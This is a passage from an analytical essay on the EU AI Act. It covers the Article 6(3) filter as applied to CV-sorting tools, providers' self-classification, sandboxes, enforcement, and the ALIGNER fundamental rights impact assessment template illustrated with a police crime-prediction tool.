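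Smuha and Yeung also object that the standards will be available only for payment, but in March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in *Public.Resource.Org* that the Commission had to give access to several harmonised standards because of an overriding public interest in disclosure. The ruling makes finished standards easier to access but does not change who writes them.

Most AI standards do not exist yet, so it is too early to judge their content. The Commission requested them in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's research service, the first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026 and the rest were still in development. The first standard covers providers' quality management systems, which concern how a company organises its work. The harder question of how to measure risks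 to rights has been left for later.

### The filter provision and a CV-sorting tool

The filter provision, Article 6(3), originated in the Council's 2022 negotiating position. It lets a provider treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if the system meets any one of four conditions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these conditions narrowly. The table applies that interpretation to software that handles job applications.

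| Condition | CV tool that would probably qualify | CV tool that would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Performs a narrow procedural task | Converts CVs into a common format, or files them under the vacancy each applicant chose | Labels CVs "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improves the result of a completed human activity | Flags contradictions in a recruiter's finished shortlist | Produces a substantially different shortlist |
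| Detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Shows a recruiter where completed decisions departed from earlier practice | Infers criteria from past decisions and proposes a new outcome |
| Performs a preparatory task | Gives the recruiter the general rules that apply to the post | Recommends whom to interview |

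An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their likely performance at work. The program for ranking applicants that the software firm sold to the supermarket chain does not qualify for the exemption, both because ranking is more than a narrow procedural task and because the program evaluates each applicant. The rule also protects recruiters. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions loses the exemption because it also evaluates the interviewers' personal characteristics.

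The firm could not avoid the high-risk classification by leaving the final decision to a human. Under the draft, human involvement matters only as evidence that the software's own task is procedural, preparatory or limited to improving finished work. The firm also could not avoid it by splitting the program into an exempt module that extracts data from CVs and a second module that ranks them. The Commission would treat the two as one system if their joint output materially influenced the decision, and would apply the same approach to AI agents that work together.

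A search function is harder to classify. The Act's recitals give searching as an example of a preparatory task, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the draft exempts a tool that organises information in CVs to make recruiters' searches easier. But Annex III expressly covers software that filters job applications. A tool that responds to a search for "forklift licence" by showing every matching CV in order of arrival is probably exempt. If it ranks the CVs by relevance instead, it has begun to evaluate the applicants, and recruiters may never read the CVs at the bottom of a long list.

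The draft also favours providers in its reading of the first sentence of Article 6(3), which refers to systems that pose no significant risk of harm. In the Commission's view, this sentence does not create a separate risk test, so a system that meets one condition can be exempt even if certain risks remain. As a safeguard, providers must read each condition narrowly and in light of the requirement that the system does not materially influence the decision.

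The Act required the Commission to issue the guidelines by 2 February 2026, but it published only a draft, on 19 May. According to Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. Even the final version will not be binding. The law firm McCann FitzGerald concluded in *Employment Spotlight* that the filter "offers limited relief" for employers.

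### How providers classify their own systems

Interviews carried out before the draft appeared show why a narrow reading matters. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), draws on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts about systems used in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden.

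People who worked with the same system sometimes classified it differently. One interviewee thought a system was not high-risk because it processed no personal data, and another thought so because safeguards had removed every risk. Neither reason appears in the Act. The provider of a tool that assesses young children's reading thought the tool performed a narrow procedural task because it was a small part of a larger system. Others relied on a human's ability to overrule the output.

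FRA also found that none of the providers or deployers it interviewed assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical performance and legal or business risks, and some tested for bias. No interviewee in the employment field mentioned the freedom to choose an occupation, and none in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. Companies that overlook such risks cannot judge whether they are acceptable, which supports Smuha and Yeung's doubts about leaving that decision to them.

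The study's sample was small, and its interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, before the Commission had issued guidance and long before the high-risk duties applied. The interviewees' answers showed more confusion than bad faith. Better guidance can reduce that confusion, and the Commission's draft guidance rejects several of the arguments that interviewees used, but guidance cannot remove the commercial incentive to find a system exempt.

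Besides using the filter, a provider can avoid the high-risk rules by arguing that its product is not an AI system. FRA, citing a 2024 post by T. Bobev on CiTiP's blog, notes that the Act's definition may require a minimum level of autonomy. One provider of employment software told FRA that the definition pushes companies to say they use only regression, a long-established statistical technique, although such tools "can be just as problematic". Using the filter leaves a record, but a provider that considers its software outside the definition has nothing to register.

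### The opposite complaint and the case for sandboxes

Many businesses have the opposite objection, that the Act already requires too much of them. Smuha and Yeung partly agree. They expect compliance to burden small companies more than large technology firms that can afford teams of lawyers.

Much of the burden comes from not knowing which rules apply. In a 2023 review cited by FRA, appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, examined more than 100 AI systems used in companies. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk but could not classify about 40%. The review predates the filter, so the proportions may have changed, but two of FRA's experts still warned that uncertainty could make organisations reluctant to use high-risk AI. Other interviewees thought the Act would benefit them commercially by helping them build better products and holding their competitors to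 the same rules.

Critics on both sides want clearer rules but disagree about the remedy. Businesses asked for simpler duties and more time, and the legislators postponed the high-risk rules. Smuha and Yeung want public authorities or independent experts to check systems before they are sold, which would give providers more certainty but add delays and costs.

Yordanova's 2022 article *The EU AI Act* weighed the advantages and drawbacks of regulatory sandboxes and standardisation as ways to leave room for innovation while fully protecting fundamental rights. Both can adapt to new technology faster than legislation can. A firm that completes a sandbox receives a report from the authority, which it can use to help show that it complies.

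A sandbox could also provide some of the early public scrutiny that Smuha and Yeung find missing. If the software firm tested its ranking program in one, the authority could question the firm's choice of data before any applicant was affected. But participation is voluntary, so a firm that wants to avoid scrutiny will not take part.

Yordanova pointed out in an interview with the Knowledge Centre Data & Society (2021), a month before the Commission's proposal, that a national authority running a sandbox cannot lift requirements imposed by EU law. She considered it debatable whether the EU treaties allowed a central EU body to do so, as some people thought. The legislators later wrote limited concessions into the Act. Firms that follow the authority's guidance in good faith are protected from fines, and Article 59 lets participants reuse personal data, under strict conditions, to develop certain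 systems in the public interest.

It is uncertain whether this is enough to attract companies. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies three challenges for member states: having the capacity to run a sandbox, coordinating with one another, and making participation attractive to providers. Financial regulators have long used sandboxes, but an AI sandbox has to deal with issues ranging from physical safety to discrimination. The 2026 amendment gave member states an extra year to set up a sandbox.

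### Who enforces the rules

Enforcement is split between the Commission's AI Office and national market surveillance authorities. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and has been able to fine their providers since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These providers have no harmonised standards to rely on, because the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. It points them to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not create a presumption of compliance.

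National authorities supervise most high-risk systems. They can demand documentation and, in certain circumstances, training data and source code. They can also order a provider to withdraw a product. For systems used in policing, migration and the courts, the Act normally gives this role to data protection authorities. Under Article 77, equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also demand documents the Act requires.

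Lawyers disagree about how active the national authorities can be. Smuha and Yeung describe their role as reactive, because an authority evaluates a system after finding sufficient reason to consider it a risk. Verfassungsblog describes wider powers under the EU's general law on market surveillance, including the power to open investigations on their own initiative. On that view, the main obstacle is a lack of resources. FRA reported in 2024 that some data protection authorities were already struggling to carry out their duties, partly because laws such as the AI Act had given them new ones.

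Supervising the use of the filter will test these authorities. Under the Act as adopted, a provider that relies on the filter must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and the Commission's 2026 draft still has a section on registration. If an authority finds that a provider misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk rules, it can fine the provider. The database should make such cases easier to find, since journalists, competitors and rejected applicants can read the provider's short justification. In law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, however, the entries are not public, and providers do not have to state which condition they rely on or why. FRA therefore asked the Commission and national authorities to watch these areas especially closely. It also recommended that the Commission use its power to delete a condition from the filter if providers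 interpret it too broadly.

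## Fundamental rights impact assessments and a template for the police

The company that develops a crime prediction tool cannot know in which neighbourhoods a police force will use it, or what officers will do with the results. Article 27 therefore requires certain deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights themselves, before they first use it. *Ensuring fundamental rights compliance and trustworthiness of law enforcement AI systems* (Casaburo and Marsh, 2024) describes a template that helps police forces do this, the ALIGNER Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (AFRIA). Donatella Casaburo was then at CiTiP, and Irina Marsh was at the British company CBRNE Ltd.

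### From Parliament's amendment to Article 27

Neither the Commission's 2021 proposal nor the Council's 2022 position required a fundamental rights impact assessment. Parliament added the requirement in June 2023 as Article 29a of its text. In the negotiations that ended in December 2023, the three institutions kept the requirement but made it much narrower.

| | Parliament's text | Adopted Act |
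|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | Every deployer of an Annex III system, except in critical infrastructure | Public bodies, private bodies providing public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems |
| Affected groups | Deployers other than small firms had to involve representatives as far as possible, and allow six weeks for responses | No duty; recital 96 suggests involving them where appropriate |
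| Risks without a mitigation plan | The deployer had to refrain from using the system | No such rule |
| Environmental harm | Part of the assessment | Not mentioned |
| Publication | Public authorities had to publish a summary | The summary goes into the EU database, but not for police systems |

People affected by a system can tell a deployer things its staff may not know, such as how often officers stop them without a reason. Under the adopted text, a police force can complete its assessment without speaking to any of them. It could also find a critical risk, use the system anyway and still comply with Article 27, although the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights or another law might forbid the use.

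### What deployers must do

Article 27 of the EU AI Act applies to private firms that provide no public service only if they use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. It does not cover systems that detect financial fraud.

The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, and which groups of people the system is likely to affect. It must then identify the specific risks of harm to those people, taking account of the provider's instructions, and describe how humans will oversee the system. It must explain what it will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. In similar cases it can rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider. If any of this information changes while the system is in use, the deployer must update it.

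Under Article 27(3) of the EU AI Act (2024), the deployer must send the results of its assessment to the market surveillance authority but does not need the authority's approval. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), published by a Spanish consumer federation, describes the duty as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements. The Act as adopted also omits Article 27 from its list of duties that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, so penalties depend on national law.

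Some industry groups wanted the 2026 amendment to abolish the assessment. ECNL, a civil society organisation that campaigned against abolition, reports in *AI Omnibus* (2026) that the legislators kept the assessment and allowed deployers to refer to their data protection impact assessment for matters already covered there. The same deal made the public database less useful for checking providers because, according to ECNL, it removed the justification that a provider must give for using the filter provision.

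### ALIGNER and its survey

ALIGNER was an EU-funded project on the use of AI by the police and by criminals. The project's own *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, published in the EU's research database CORDIS, describes two advisory boards with more than 60 experts. One represented law enforcement agencies, and the other brought together scientific, industrial and ethical expertise. The project held eight workshops with participants from policing, civil society, policymaking, research and industry.

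Between May and August 2022, ALIGNER ran an online survey of people working in law enforcement to find out what new capabilities they needed. Of the respondents, 22% did not use AI in their work and 30% used it very little. To explain this limited use, 24% cited institutional and technical obstacles, such as complex procurement or a lack of training data, and the other 76% cited societal, legal or ethical obstacles. Of all participants, 49% referred to fundamental rights and ethical constraints.

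Casaburo and Marsh do not give the number of respondents or explain how the project recruited them, so the percentages may not represent European police forces in general. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and police use of AI has probably grown since. But respondents cited law and ethics far more often than technology, which explains why the project produced a legal template.

### How the two templates work

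A force completes one AFRIA for each AI system and each purpose, or set of connected purposes. The AFRIA begins with a table of preliminary information on the system, the circumstances in which officers will use it, the people and areas affected, and the team making the assessment. Casaburo and Marsh recommend a team with legal, technical and operational expertise.

The first template, also called the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment, deals with the rights that police AI is most likely to affect. It has four sections:

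- the presumption of innocence, and the rights to an effective remedy and a fair trial;
- equality and non-discrimination;
- freedom of expression and information;
- private life and the protection of personal data.

Each section lists "challenges", which are features of a system that could harm the right. Where possible, they are worded negatively, such as "there is no way to contest the result". People tend to agree with questionnaire statements, and with this wording an assessor who agrees too readily will report a problem instead of hiding one. In the next column, the team explains how far each challenge applies and must give reasons if it decides that one does not. It then rates the severity and likelihood of the risk, each on a five-point scale.

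| Level | Severity for the people affected | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insignificant: no consequences | Rare: only in exceptional circumstances |
| 2 | Minor: few consequences | Unlikely: may happen, but probably will not |
| 3 | Moderate: some harm | Possible: may happen, and probably will |
| 4 | Major: significant harm | Likely: probably in many or most circumstances |
| 5 | Extreme: significantly detrimental harm | Almost certain: in many or most circumstances |

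A matrix combines the two ratings into an overall level of low, limited, serious or critical. The definitions contain no numbers, and some are so similar that two careful teams could disagree about whether wrongful questioning by the police is "significant" or "significantly detrimental" harm.

In the second template, AI System Governance, the force records what it will do about the risks. The template's seven sections follow the requirements for trustworthy AI that the Commission's expert group published in 2019, from human oversight to accountability. Each section breaks a requirement into components and lists minimum standards for them. When a standard could reduce a risk from the first template, that risk and its rating automatically appear next to the standard. The team explains how it will meet the standard and whether this makes the harm less severe or less likely. It then rates the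 risk again, names a department and sets a timeline for the work.

Casaburo and Marsh revised both templates after the Act's adoption to cover everything in Article 27. They match the governance template to the last item in Article 27(1), which concerns measures to take if a risk materialises. But most of the template is about preventing harm, so a force should also record what it will do for anyone the system has already harmed. The accountability section, which covers redress, is the natural place for this.

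### A crime prediction tool as an example

Casaburo and Marsh illustrate AFRIA with a tool that predicts a person's risk of committing a crime. A police force must first check whether such a tool is legal. Article 5(1)(d) bans AI that predicts this risk solely from profiling or from a person's personality traits, and mitigation would not make a banned system lawful. A tool that also relies on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity may fall outside the ban and be high-risk instead.

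Suppose a police force has a lawful tool that scores people with burglary convictions. The entries below, including the overall risk levels, are invented, but they are based on dangers the paper describes.

| Step | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Preliminary information | The tool scores people in one city every Monday, and officers use the scores to decide whom to question |
| Challenge | There is no way for a person to contest the score |
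| Evaluation | Officers do not mention the score, and the vendor cannot explain individual results |
| First rating | Major and likely; overall level critical |
| Mitigation | An analyst who can reject any score must find independent grounds for suspicion before officers act; the force keeps the reasons for later disclosure to the defence |
| Second rating | Major but unlikely; overall level limited |
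| Responsibility | Intelligence department, before first use |

The force would repeat this for the other rights. For equality, it would have to consider that crime records partly reflect where the police have looked. If officers patrol one district twice as often as another with the same crime rate, they will probably record more offences there, and its residents may receive higher scores. For freedom of expression, it would consider whether people might avoid protests if the tool also drew on their social media posts. For privacy, it would consider that a score is new personal data, which the person may not know exists.

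The second rating in the table depends on the analyst. Casaburo and Marsh cite research that people tend to overrule AI mainly when its results conflict with their stereotypes. An analyst who rejected high scores more readily for some groups than for others would protect some people's presumption of innocence but make discrimination worse. The force should therefore rate the risk of discrimination again after adding the analyst.

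AFRIA requires the team to review the assessment throughout the system's life and update it after significant changes, for instance if the vendor retrains the model or the force starts scoring people for a different crime.

### Feedback on the design and evidence of use

A supervisor can use a completed AFRIA to see which risks a force considered, why it dismissed others and who was responsible for each safeguard, but not to establish whether the ratings were right. To check the ratings, someone would have to compare them with later outcomes, such as the number of wrongful stops or successful complaints. Researchers could also have two teams assess the same system and then compare their answers.

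Casaburo and Marsh write that workshops and conference presentations "validated" the templates. Police practitioners, AI developers, lawyers, ethicists and civil society representatives commented on the method, its completeness and its usability. Consultation on a design can reveal a confusing question or a missing right, but it does not test whether the finished tool leads to better decisions. For this feedback, the paper cites a 2023 project report that predates the revision for the adopted Act.

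According to ALIGNER's own account on CORDIS, several law enforcement agencies and other research projects have taken up its results to assess whether AI technologies comply with the Act, and CBRNE Ltd contributed the AFRIA work to European and international standardisation. The project does not name the agencies, and its claim about uptake refers to its results in general rather than to AFRIA specifically. It gives no example of a police force that changed or abandoned a purchase because of AFRIA.

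### Risk scores and proportionality

The main objection to a template of this kind is that a risk score cannot settle a conflict between rights. Calvi, Casiraghi and colleagues (2025) made this objection to the official template, not to AFRIA, in *Contribution to "targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk"*, a response to the Commission. They argue that combining the probability and severity of harm may be insufficient, because a deployer may have to decide which of two rights should prevail. That requires a legal assessment of necessity and proportionality, for which deployers need guidance. The seven authors belong to the d.pia.lab, a research network based at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and one of them, Cesar Augusto Fontanillo Lopez, was also affiliated with CiTiP.

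The burglary tool could easily produce such a conflict. The force might need data on people's ethnicity to find out whether the scores disadvantage an ethnic minority. Collecting that data could reduce the risk of discrimination but increase the intrusion into private life. The force would record both changes in AFRIA, but the matrix cannot determine whether the lower risk of discrimination justifies the greater intrusion.

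A low score also does not make a tool necessary. Smuha and colleagues saw the same weakness in the 2021 draft's test of residual risk. A serious interference with fundamental rights may still be lawful if the reason is strong enough, as when the police search for a kidnapped child.

Casaburo and Marsh discuss proportionality using the test in Article 52 of the Charter, which requires any limitation of a right to have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, genuinely serve a recognised objective and be proportionate. They note that fighting crime does not by itself justify a limitation, and advise police forces to compare a technology's effects on rights with those of the alternatives. They also present AFRIA as a reflection exercise that complements other legal assessments. A force could therefore write its proportionality reasoning in the evaluation column.

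This is only a partial answer, because the templates as the paper describes them have no separate step for the Charter test. A force could fill in every column without asking whether it needs the tool. Its data protection assessment may not fill the gap because, unlike the GDPR, the Law Enforcement Directive, which governs police data, does not expressly require the assessment to examine necessity and proportionality. Adding a page to the templates on the legal basis, the evidence of benefit and the less intrusive options would largely fix this.

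A newer method has the same limitation, because the assessor must still decide which right should give way. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, proposed elements for a model template in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), then set out the method in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026), a note advising researchers on EU-funded projects. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the method uses four levels of likelihood and severity for each right, without numerical scores or averages across rights. Banning averages keeps a small risk to privacy from hiding a large risk of discrimination. Rijo's title calls this a Commission method, although the note states that it is not official EU guidance.

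Calvi and colleagues also asked for diverse teams of assessors, guidance on when to consult affected people, and clear criteria for revising an assessment. AFRIA partly meets each request. It recommends a team with several kinds of expertise, though not necessarily one that includes anyone from the communities under surveillance. It requires updates after significant changes, but not at fixed intervals.

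### The official template and data protection assessments

Casaburo and Marsh offered AFRIA partly because no official template existed. The European Commission published a draft template on 16 November 2026 and announced it in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and the template's questions follow the structure of Article 27(1). A draft explanatory notice covers who must carry out an assessment, when they must do it, and how this duty relates to the provider's duties. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and deployers must comply from 2 December 2027.

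Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it to carry out the assessment and notify the authority. A police force could still work through AFRIA to think about the risks but would have to transfer its answers to the official form. The Commission also plans an automated version on its information platform, though Calvi and colleagues had warned that the assessment must not become a box-ticking exercise or be fully automatable.

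Many deployers will also have to do a data protection impact assessment of the same system. Calvi and colleagues proposed attaching it to the new assessment, which could then concentrate on other rights. For the burglary tool, the attachment would cover the security and accuracy of personal data and part of the effect on private life. The force would still need to examine the presumption of innocence, discrimination and freedom of expression. Calvi and colleagues also wanted both assessments to use compatible risk scales, so that a "serious" risk would mean the same in each.

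The European Data Protection Board published its own draft template in April 2026 (Liebermann, 2026, *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation*). It is for assessments under the GDPR, so it may suit a hospital or a bank better than a police force working under the Law Enforcement Directive.

The AI Office also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try its draft on one of their own systems. If it has to choose among volunteers, the Office intends to balance areas of use, types and sizes of deployer, and member states.
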